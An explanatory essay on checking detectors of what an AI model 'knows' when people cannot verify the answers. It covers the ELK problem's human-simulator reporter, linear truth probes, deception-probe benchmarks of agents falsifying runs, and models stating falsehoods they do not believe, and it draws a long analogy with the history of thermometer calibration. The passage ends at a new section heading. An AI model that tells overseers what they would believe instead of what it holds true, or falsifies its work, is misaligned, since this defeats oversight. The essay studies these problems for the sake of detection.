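# Validating detectors of machine knowledge when people cannot check the answers

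## What a latent-knowledge detector is and why it is hard to check

A latent-knowledge detector is a tool meant to report what an AI model holds true, regardless of what the model says. Some detectors use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, and others use patterns in its answers. "Latent" means hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any fact that the questioner cannot observe directly, whether or not the model can. Researchers build these detectors because a model can give a wrong answer while its internal state still contains the right one, and because models now work on problems whose answers nobody can check.

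Suppose a model has written the control software for an infusion pump. Engineers have read the code and found nothing wrong, the usual tests pass, and no one has managed to formally prove the program correct. The code could still contain a fault too subtle for the engineers to notice. Someone gives the model the statement "this program is correct", and a detector connected to the model's internals returns "true". Whether the program is correct is a superhuman question, meaning one that a model may be able to answer but whose answer people cannot currently verify.

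It is unclear what would justify believing the detector's reading. The engineers cannot confirm it, since they have already done their best. The model's own assurance does not help, because the detector exists to check it. The detector's record on programs with known faults is real evidence, but it covers only the checkable range, the cases in which people can get the correct answer by other means. A detector that followed the opinion of a good engineer would have the same record.

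### The guarded diamond

That last possibility is central to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named and described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. Their example is a building called the SmartVault, which uses many sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. The owner cannot work out how to operate all the machinery, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. The owner judges these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

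Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. The video ends with a diamond on the screen whether a plan keeps thieves out, lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, so nothing in it would lead the search to choose real protection over the other two. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every camera at once, and partly because they want methods that work in the worst case.

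If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after someone has interfered with the lens, its computation must contain information about the interference. To get that information out, they imagine a reporter, an extra output component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone watching can see what happened. They hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a reporter that learns to answer correctly on questions people can check also answers correctly on questions people cannot check.

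Two very different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space. The human's net has a coarser variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's net and sets the human variable to match. The other, the human simulator, takes from the predictor only what a person would see (the opening of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video) and works out what a person would conclude.

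Both reporters give the same answers on every example that people label correctly. They therefore have the same loss, the numerical penalty that training is designed to reduce, so training on these examples favours neither. But if a clever theft fools a labeller even once, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the wrong label, over the direct translator, which is penalised for giving the correct answer.

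The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when appearance and reality differ. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is on its pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the safe world and "no" in the robbed one. In the robbed world, this is a separating question, meaning one on which the truth and a rival quantity (here human opinion) have different answers. Experimenters can create some separating questions by staging a hack that they know about, and can add them to the training set. But a simulator of better-informed people would fit the enlarged set just as well as the direct translator, so the ambiguity would remain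 for any hack that those people would miss.

Christiano and colleagues accept that no real model does tidy inference on a Bayes net, but they argue that a trustworthy training method should at least work in a case this simple, and they doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting any easier. They show that training could produce a human simulator but do not estimate how often it would. They find it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor has already worked out, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

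Most attempts to break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator have failed in theory. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for proposals, received 197, and paid out 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It published a counterexample to each of the main families of entry. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes worlds that look alike. A dishonest reporter can earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the worlds a person would consider possible. Another idea was to penalise sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. In one example, thieves raise a screen in front of the camera faster and faster, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer flips at that attempt although the world has hardly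 changed, while the direct translator's barely moves. The penalty would work if the predictor's internal state changed smoothly along with the world, but it may not, because a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences can turn one situation into its opposite by inserting the word "not".

Researchers still frame the problem in these terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training models under a range of stricter and looser overseers, starts from the same pair of reporters. Friedl and colleagues prefer to call one of these reporters the "evaluation simulator", because the judge may be a machine. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can exclude this reporter with certainty.

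### How a linear probe works

The reporter is a thought experiment. In practice, researchers most often use a much simpler device called a probe, which is a small, usually linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list that may contain several thousand numbers. The researcher feeds the model statements already labelled true or false and records the vector h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token, without changing the model's weights. The researcher then looks for a direction w that separates the vectors of the two classes. The simplest choice is the average vector of one class minus the average vector of the other, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline for detecting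 deception. To classify a new statement, the researcher projects its vector onto w and compares the resulting score with a threshold.

The calculation can be done by hand if each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. Let the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2). The direction is the difference, (2, −1). The average true statement scores 2×3 − 1 = 5 along this direction and the average false one scores 2×1 − 2 = 0, so the midpoint, 2.5, is a reasonable threshold. A new statement whose vector is (2.5, 1) scores 2×2.5 − 1 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe returns "true".

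Most researchers fit the direction by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, the score is s = w·h/κ + b, where κ is a fixed scale and b an adjustable offset. Fitting picks the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training texts, where y is +1 for falsehoods and −1 for the rest. A falsehood that scores +3 adds about 0.05 to the total, and one that scores −3 adds about 3.05, so the fit penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The study fits a separate probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

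Truth enters the procedure only through the labels. The fit finds whatever best separates the two sets of vectors, so if two properties sort the training examples in the same way, the probe may be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example, using a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. In the ally's half of the game, the true bit and the answer the rules prescribe are the same. A probe fitted on that half alone ranked the rival's half almost perfectly backwards, while a probe fitted on both halves, using the same activations, ranked the rival's half without error. This is the same ambiguity that the human simulator raises, and it arises here in a probe with only one direction and one threshold.

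### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is reversed, which is still informative, as it was with Jayabahu's backward probe. Computing an AUROC requires knowing which items are true, so no one can compute it for superhuman questions.

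AUROC also ignores the threshold, which matters a great deal in use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, replayed recorded runs of agents built on Google's Gemini through a smaller open model and probed the smaller model's activations for signs of falsification. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of innocent turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A monitor that checks millions of turns may well need a false-alarm rate below 1%.

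A badly placed decision threshold can make a model look as if it is withholding what it knows. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. But the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The score for "yes" was higher for every conclusion, and moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. The probe did add something, but far less than the contrast between 50% and 0.964 suggests.

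### True, honest and decodable answers

When the detector returns "true" for the pump software, the word could mean any of three things, and much confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. Friedl and colleagues define two of them exactly. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the model's own picture of the world makes most probable. If the program contains a fault that the model has overlooked, "The program is correct" is an honest but false answer. A perfect latent-knowledge detector would then return "true" for software that makes the pump fail.

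Friedl and colleagues also prove that a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it has enough information to guess correctly and enough ability to use that information. This is somewhat reassuring for very capable models. But to rely on the result for a particular question beyond human ability, a person would have to know that the model meets these conditions, and a probe score does not establish that.

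Decodability is a weaker requirement than honesty. An answer is decodable if an outside observer can predict it from the activations. Villuri and colleagues use "know" in roughly this sense, to mean how well a linear observer can recover the correct verdict at a given layer. Their definition makes knowledge measurable, but it also covers much that no one would call belief. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe that recovers the bit may only be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the model believes or uses it.

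A model also may not use the information that a probe can decode. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) instructed models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in the year 1500. The models then affirmed between 41% and 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without the instruction. The readings of truth probes moved in the same direction, but removing the probed directions from the activations shrank the effect by at most 13%, so the answers mostly did not depend on those directions. Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect, and the result covers only linear probes, but it shows that a probe's readings can rise and fall with a model's answers without measuring what produces those answers.

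A proper test of a detector would therefore need models whose beliefs the testers know and whose statements contradict those beliefs. Such models are hard to make. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the models previously trained for this purpose do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. It concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

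### The circularity of measurement

A fault in a detector is rarely obvious. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) points out in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that measurements of a model's internals tend to fail by returning a plausible number instead of an error message, so a broken instrument's output can be mistaken for a discovery. Physical instruments tend to fail in the same way, and philosophers of science have studied how people came to trust them.

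Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, stated this difficulty precisely in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He called it "the problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes set it out in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. This requires a law that gives X as a function of Y, X = f(Y). We cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because we would need to know the values of both X and Y.

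For a thermometer, X is temperature and Y is the height of a column of liquid. Makers can mark the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into equal parts, but these parts stand for equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26. In an interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang described two ways to check that mercury expands evenly, both of them circular. One is to plot its volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. The other is to derive the expansion from a theory of heat, but a trustworthy theory of heat rests on measurements made with thermometers.

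For a latent-knowledge detector, X is what the model holds true about the pump software, Y is the probe's score, and f is the rule that turns scores into verdicts. The parallel is close, but the detector is harder to check because even inside the checkable range, people know the facts but do not directly know the model's beliefs. When a researcher labels "Paris is in France" as true and trains a probe on it, the label is evidence of what the model holds true only if we assume the model got the answer right. That assumption is reasonable for simple geography, but it weakens as the questions get harder.

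We could avoid this problem by defining X as whatever the instrument measures, but then the instrument could never be wrong. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that length by ruler and length by light pulse are, strictly, two quantities. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, lists problems with this proposal, the first of which is that it makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. Applied to probes, it would make "what the model knows" mean "what this probe reads", and the probe's verdict on the pump software would not help anyone who has to use the pump.

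Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains their view that scientists work out what a quantity is and how to measure it at the same time, using each answer to correct the other. On this view, the process seems unjustified only to someone who insists on a starting point free of all assumptions.

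In practice, this correction has taken three forms. Consistency tests check whether an instrument gives the same readings when its makers vary details that should not matter. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers this way in the 1840s. Convergence tests check whether methods that rest on different assumptions arrive at the same value. The third form, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which then corrects the first. For example, people came to trust early heat-measuring devices because the readings agreed with the sense of touch, and then used those devices to correct it.

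None of these needs known values of X, so they are attractive for superhuman questions. But a human simulator might satisfy all of them. Human opinion is fairly consistent, ten probes fitted to the same human labels could agree because of the labels, and repeated refinement could settle ever more precisely on what people would believe. A shared error is a fault common to several methods that makes them agree on a wrong answer. How scientists have guarded against shared errors matters as much as how they reached agreement.

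The sciences most relevant to this problem differ in how much independent evidence they had for checking their measurements. Thermometer makers had no known temperatures between their fixed points. Archaeologists could test radiocarbon dating on objects of known age, but only over part of its range. Physicists used many unrelated methods to measure Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Doctors must sometimes judge a test for a disease that has no definitive test, and any second test they compare it with may well be wrong about the same patients. Gravitational-wave physicists feed artificial signals into their detectors, much as AI researchers plant known facts in a model and see whether a probe finds them. Lie detection and tests for consciousness try to measure a state of mind, and the person being tested may have a reason to mislead the examiner.

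## Thermometers: calibration with no known temperatures

### From touch to a numbered scale

Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch, but touch can give contradictory results. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The same water cannot be both, so people could tell that touch was unreliable without a better measure to check it against.

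*Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) reports that Galileo built a thermoscope in the 1590s on a principle that ancient writers had already described. A glass bulb of air sits above a narrow tube whose lower end stands in water. When the bulb warms, the air expands and pushes the water down the tube. Without numbers on the tube, the device can only rank things as hotter or colder, but it gives a single reading for the lukewarm bucket.

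Chang thinks people were right to side with the thermoscope when it disagreed with touch, although they had first trusted it because it agreed with touch. According to NYU's notes, a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but the old one's authority is not unconditional. This is the simplest case of epistemic iteration. The new standard may only add detail, as when makers put numbers on a device that could previously only rank temperatures, or it may correct the old standard. Chang compares correction to looking through scratched glasses and still seeing well enough to find the scratches.

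To put numbers on a thermoscope, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Their early choices included melting butter, the first night frost, the hottest water a still hand could bear and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. A thermometer of 1754, now in Utrecht, has eighteen scales side by side. A thermoscope can rule out the worst candidates without anyone knowing their temperatures. If the liquid returns to the same mark every time the bulb goes into melting ice, then melting ice is a plausible fixed point.

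Boiling water nearly failed this test. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in the boiling point they showed. Air pressure explained part of the spread. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also affected the boiling point. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. The material of the vessel mattered too. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured a boiling point of 101.232 °C in glass and 100.000 °C in metal.

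Henry Cavendish, an English physicist and chemist, recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. This worked well. In 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam free of dust can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty, and thermometer makers had relied on it without knowing that it would have failed in cleaner air.

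Even two perfect fixed points do not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers disagree there, and the size of the disagreement changes along the scale. When a mercury thermometer reads 25, an alcohol one reads 22 and a water one reads 5. At 75 on the mercury thermometer, the alcohol one reads 70 and the water one 57.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a liquid's volume at temperature t is proportional to 1 + at + bt², where a is the steady part of the expansion and b measures how much the expansion speeds up. A thermometer made with this liquid and marked at 0 and 100 will read

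r = (at + bt²) / (a + 100b),

so its error is

r − t = b · t(t − 100) / (a + 100b).

The error is zero at 0 and 100 degrees for any liquid, because the maker set those marks by hand. If b is positive, the thermometer reads low between the marks and high above them. The factor t(t − 100) is −2,500 at 50 degrees and 87,500 at 350, so a thermometer that reads a tenth of a degree low at 50 will read 3.5 degrees high at 350. An error too small to notice within an instrument's calibration range can therefore become large outside it.

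De Luc tried to get around the problem by creating known temperatures. He reasoned that equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should mix to the halfway temperature, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc announced that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. His reasoning assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree wherever it starts. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy, who both treated heat as a fluid called caloric, disputed this assumption. Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc calculated, and Haüy that they must be cooler. They could not settle the question by measuring how much heat water takes up per degree, because that would have required a thermometer they already trusted.

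### Regnault's comparability tests

Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when the maker varies their construction, a requirement he called comparability. He did not try to show that any thermometer gave the true temperature. Comparability rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the temperature of the bath. Regnault could therefore test thermometers at 350 °C, far above the highest fixed point.

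Mercury thermometers failed. The height of the mercury depends on how much more the mercury expands than the glass around it, and different glasses expand differently. These are the readings Regnault published in 1847, as NYU reproduces them from Chang's book, in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal | 100.00 | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
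| Mercury in ordinary glass | 100.00 | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 100.00 | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 100.00 | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

All four instruments agree at 100 because their makers marked them there. By 350 degrees, the crystal and ordinary-glass thermometers are 6.5 degrees apart. A single comparison can also be misleading. The ordinary-glass thermometer matches the air thermometer to within 0.05 degrees at 250, but only because its readings go from too low at 200 to too high at 300.

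Regnault then tested air thermometers, which hold a fixed amount of air at nearly constant volume and use its pressure to indicate temperature. He compared two instruments containing air of different densities, with pressures at 0 °C of 762.75 and 583.07 millimetres of mercury. In the hottest bath, they read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. They stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other throughout, although the two largest gaps came at the two highest temperatures. Machin adds that hydrogen gave the same readings as air.

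Not every gas thermometer agreed with the air thermometer. One filled with sulphur dioxide matched it at 97.56 degrees but read 317.73 when the air thermometer read 320.68. Regnault could therefore have defended only air and the gases that behaved like it.

The tests gave him good grounds for rejecting mercury as a standard at high temperatures, but they could not show that air thermometers were correct. Changing the density of the air reveals an error that depends on density, but if air had the same error at every density, the readings would still agree. There are always more details to vary, so, as Granados Mateo notes, someone eventually has to judge that the agreement is good enough to go on with. The test might also have left him without a standard, since every type of thermometer could have failed it, or two types could have passed while disagreeing with each other.

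Regnault's method was strong because it assumed so little. De Luc's mixtures depended on an unproven claim about water, whereas Regnault needed almost no theory of heat. He did use a mercury thermometer, the instrument he was discrediting, inside his air apparatus to find the temperature of the air in the connecting tubes. Any resulting error would have been small, because the tubes held little air and it stayed at moderate temperatures, where mercury thermometers agree well with each other and with air thermometers. In any case, he judged the thermometers by comparing their final readings.

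A researcher can test a latent-knowledge detector in the same way, by fitting several probes with different training examples or at different layers and comparing their readings on superhuman questions. If the probes disagree about whether the pump software is correct, at least one reading of what the model holds true is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the readings are right, because shared human labels could also produce it.

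### Kelvin's scale and successive correction

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked alongside Regnault in Paris in 1845 and went on to give temperature a definition that mentions no particular substance. He based it on the Carnot engine, an imaginary frictionless engine that takes in heat at a hot place, turns some of it into work and releases the rest at a cold place. In his first version, of 1848, every degree yields the same amount of work from a unit of heat. He revised it after James Joule convinced him that heat and work are convertible. Under the definition of 1854, the temperatures of the two places are proportional to the heat taken in and released:

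T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If a perfect engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, the absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition alone was not enough to measure how hot a bath was. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas, whose pressure times volume is exactly proportional to absolute temperature, would read Kelvin's temperature directly. Real gases are close to ideal, and Joule and Thomson found a way to measure how close. They let gas flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, while a real gas generally warms or cools slightly, and the size of the change shows how far the gas departs from the ideal. An ordinary thermometer is accurate enough to measure this change, because a small percentage error in a small change hardly affects the result.

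The corrections were tiny. According to the table in NYU's notes, an air thermometer reads 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300 °C. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society of Edinburgh*, credits Joule and Thomson with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the thermodynamic scale. The air thermometer had turned out to be nearly right, on grounds quite different from Regnault's reasons for choosing it.

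There is still a circle here. The correction depends on the absolute temperature, which is the thing the thermometer is supposed to find. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by correcting in rounds. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the small departure from ideal behaviour. From the Joule–Thomson results, they estimated

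φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice, about 273.

Suppose that a gas at standard pressure gives pv/R = 300. If the gas were ideal, its temperature would be 300 kelvins. The first round pretends that it is, and uses 300 to work out φ:

φ = 0.001173 × (273/300)³ = 0.000884.

The corrected temperature is then 300/(1 − 0.000884) = 300.2654. The second round puts this better value back into the formula for φ, which gives 0.000882 and a temperature of 300.2647. The first round moved the answer by about a quarter of a degree, the second by less than a thousandth, and a third would move it by about two millionths. (The example treats R as known. In practice one would also have to re-mark the thermometer at its fixed points, which changes the net correction.)

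The rounds converge because φ is so small that an error in T barely affects it. Newton's method for solving equations also improves a guess in rounds, but it can diverge if the first guess is too far from the solution. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction. According to NYU's notes on Chang's book, a small first correction is not enough, and someone should check that the corrections keep shrinking for each gas and that all the gases give the same final temperature.

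Even then, the arithmetic converges on whatever the formula implies. If a mistake had doubled the coefficient 0.001173, the same procedure would have converged just as quickly, at about 300.53. Smooth convergence shows that the assumptions are consistent with each other, but only further experiments can show whether the measured departure of the gas is right.

Physicists later found an error in gas thermometers that neither Regnault's comparisons nor Kelvin's theory had removed. Some gas sticks to the inner walls of the bulb and comes off as the bulb is heated, which disturbs the pressure. Guildner and Edsinger (1976), in *Deviation of International Practical Temperatures from Thermodynamic Temperatures*, describe a thermometer built at the US National Bureau of Standards to avoid this. They used a platinum–rhodium bulb, baked it under vacuum at 750 °C, and kept pumping until the pressure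 of contaminating gases was below a ten-thousandth of a pascal. Their results differed systematically from most earlier gas thermometry, which they attributed to removing more of the gas from the walls.

Guildner and Edsinger found that steam from boiling water, to which the international scale of 1968 assigned exactly 100 °C, is at about 99.975 °C. At 420 °C the scale was 0.066 degrees too high. These errors were many times larger than the stated uncertainties, though far too small to matter to an engineer. Most of the earlier gas thermometers shared the fault, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed it. Guildner and Edsinger found it by working out what could physically go wrong inside the bulb and then removing the cause.

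### Temperatures outside mercury's range

Mercury thermometers are unreliable in extreme cold because mercury freezes. Johann Gmelin, travelling in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120 °F (about −84 °C) and wrote that the thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. But the mercury had frozen and shrunk, so the thermometer was outside its working range and still gave a plausible number.

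The French physicist Claude Pouillet later used three kinds of thermometer to measure the freezing point of mercury. In 1837 he checked a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled, against an air thermometer down to the temperature of a paste made with dry ice. The thermocouple gave a freezing point of −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Pouillet's instruments were far better than Gmelin's, but their readings were closer to each other than to the modern value of −38.8 °C.

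Furnace temperatures were harder to measure, because mercury boils well below the temperature at which pottery is fired. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood published a scale based on his observation that clay shrinks when heated and does not swell again on cooling. The user put a small piece of clay in the kiln and measured its shrinkage afterwards to get the heat in Wedgwood degrees. The scale alone was enough to compare kilns, but not to convert Wedgwood degrees to Fahrenheit.

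Wedgwood connected the two with a piece of silver. At the lower end of its range he could compare the silver's expansion with a mercury thermometer, and at the upper end with the clay. He concluded that one Wedgwood degree equals 130 Fahrenheit degrees and that the clay scale begins at 1,077 °F. Cast iron melted at 130 Wedgwood degrees, so its melting point came out as

1,077 + 130 × 130 = 17,977 °F,

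or nearly 10,000 °C. The modern range for cast iron is 2,100 to 2,190 °F (about 1,150 to 1,200 °C). A second conversion, with roughly 63 Fahrenheit degrees to the Wedgwood degree, still gave 8,696 °F.

Wedgwood's use of silver to link his clay scale to the mercury thermometer was poorly supported, because he had no evidence that silver expands evenly or that clay shrinks evenly. Other people also found it hard to reproduce his clay pieces. His scale even put the melting points of silver and copper in the wrong order, with silver at 28 Wedgwood degrees and copper at 27, though copper melts at a higher temperature. Anyone could have discovered this error without a numbered scale by heating the two metals together and watching which melted first.

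Yet no one had a trustworthy thermometer to set against his. The rival methods, which NYU lists from Chang's book, each depended on something that nobody had shown to hold at such heats:

- Pouillet and others used air thermometers with bulbs of platinum or gold, and assumed that air went on expanding evenly far beyond the range Regnault later tested.
- Some experimenters dropped a hot object into ice or cold water and calculated its original temperature from the ice it melted or the warming of the water. This assumes that the object gives up the same heat for every degree it cools.
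- Others measured the expansion of a platinum bar, or timed how long an object took to cool, and assumed a simple law in each case.

Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as the clay pyrometer, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Their values for cast iron varied widely, from 1,601 to 3,479 °F, but all were far below Wedgwood's 17,977 °F. The methods also rested on different assumptions, so those based on the expansion of air and the melting of ice were unlikely to have both erred toward the same range. No other method agreed with Wedgwood's scale, and it was rejected.

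The rival methods agreed closely enough to rule out a scale that was wrong by a factor of eight, but their agreement did not establish the right values. For the melting point of soft iron, two of them gave 3,988 and 3,902 °F, which differ by about 2%. The modern figure is 2,700 to 2,900 °F, so both were at least 1,000 degrees too high, and the gap between them was a very poor measure of their accuracy.

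Chang draws two requirements from this history for extending a measurement into a new range. The old and new standards must agree where both work, and the new one must fit what people already know about the quantity in the new range. Potters knew, for example, that a white-hot kiln is hotter than a red-hot one. For a detector used on superhuman questions, the overlap is the set of questions people can check. Prior knowledge about the questions they can't check is harder to find, but people can often tell that two answers contradict each other even when they cannot tell which is correct.

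### What agreement proves

Chang takes Wedgwood's defeat as support for coherentism, the view that no belief justifies itself and that beliefs are justified by supporting one another. The rival methods at least agreed with one another, while Wedgwood's scale stood alone. Foundationalism, the opposing view, holds that knowledge must rest on some beliefs that need no support. To illustrate coherentism, Chang borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it in dry dock.

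Because a false set of beliefs can also be coherent, Chang uses coherence as a guide to making progress, not as proof that the present beliefs are correct. He measures progress by improvement in qualities that scientists can assess, such as consistency, precision, scope and the ability to predict things nobody had yet observed. Even if truth is the ultimate aim, he argues in a passage that NYU quotes, "it cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", because nobody can compare a theory with the truth directly.

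He goes further on temperature, holding that before scientists had connected Kelvin's abstract definition with real instruments, there were no exact values of absolute temperature to approach. In his interview with The HPS Podcast, he says that successive corrections can converge without us having to pretend that they converge on absolute truth. Convergence gives stability, which lets scientists build further. He also accepts that some lines of inquiry never converge. Alchemy produced useful discoveries but was a dead end as a means of making gold, and its practitioners had to start again from somewhere else.

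This fits the history of thermometers well, but it gives limited reassurance to anyone relying on a measurement. The engineers with the infusion pump want to know whether the program will fail. Detectors that tracked expert opinion could become more consistent, more precise and broader in scope and still be wrong about that. Of the qualities on Chang's list, successful prediction of things nobody had yet observed is the best protection against such errors, because later observations can show that a prediction was wrong.

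Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, interprets the same history in a way that still gives truth a role. Filan starts with everyday signs of heat. Fire makes things feel hotter, snow makes them feel colder, and ice melts as it warms. Each sign has various causes, but the fact that they go together suggests a common cause. On this reading, agreement between instruments matters because we would expect it if they were all responding to the same thing, not because agreement has any special power to justify beliefs. The philosopher Alistair Isaac also argues that agreement is evidence that what is measured is real.

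The common cause has to be simply related to its effects, or the argument would also pick out quantities other than temperature. For example, the absolute temperature raised to the power 2.7 rises and falls with all the same phenomena as temperature, but the laws connecting it to them are more complicated. Filan first saw this reading as a disagreement with Chang, then found that some other readers considered the two compatible, and now takes no position on whether they are. Still, Chang asks whether agreement helps inquiry to advance, while Filan asks how probable it makes a single cause.

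That probability also depends on how likely a common cause was before we saw the agreement. Suppose the odds are ten to one against a set of instruments having a single common cause, and that the agreement we observe is twenty times more likely if they do have one. The odds then become two to one in favour. If the starting odds were a thousand to one against, the same agreement would leave them at fifty to one against. Filan makes the general point that agreement supplies only the multiplying factor, here twenty, and that we still need some idea of how often quantities that people propose to measure turn out to be real.

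Filan also adds a caveat, credited to the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which had reviewed a draft. Instruments may agree because they track two different quantities that happen to move together throughout the range anyone has observed. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of a single cause when the instruments differ more in design and when they agree over a wider range. In Regnault's table, for example, the expansion of mercury in crystal tracks temperature so well up to 100 degrees that the difference hardly matters, but at 350 degrees it is off by more than ten. Where people can check the answers, truth and well-informed opinion coincide almost as closely, so agreement there, even between detectors of quite different designs, would not show which of the two they were measuring.

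## Radiocarbon dating: calibration on objects of known age

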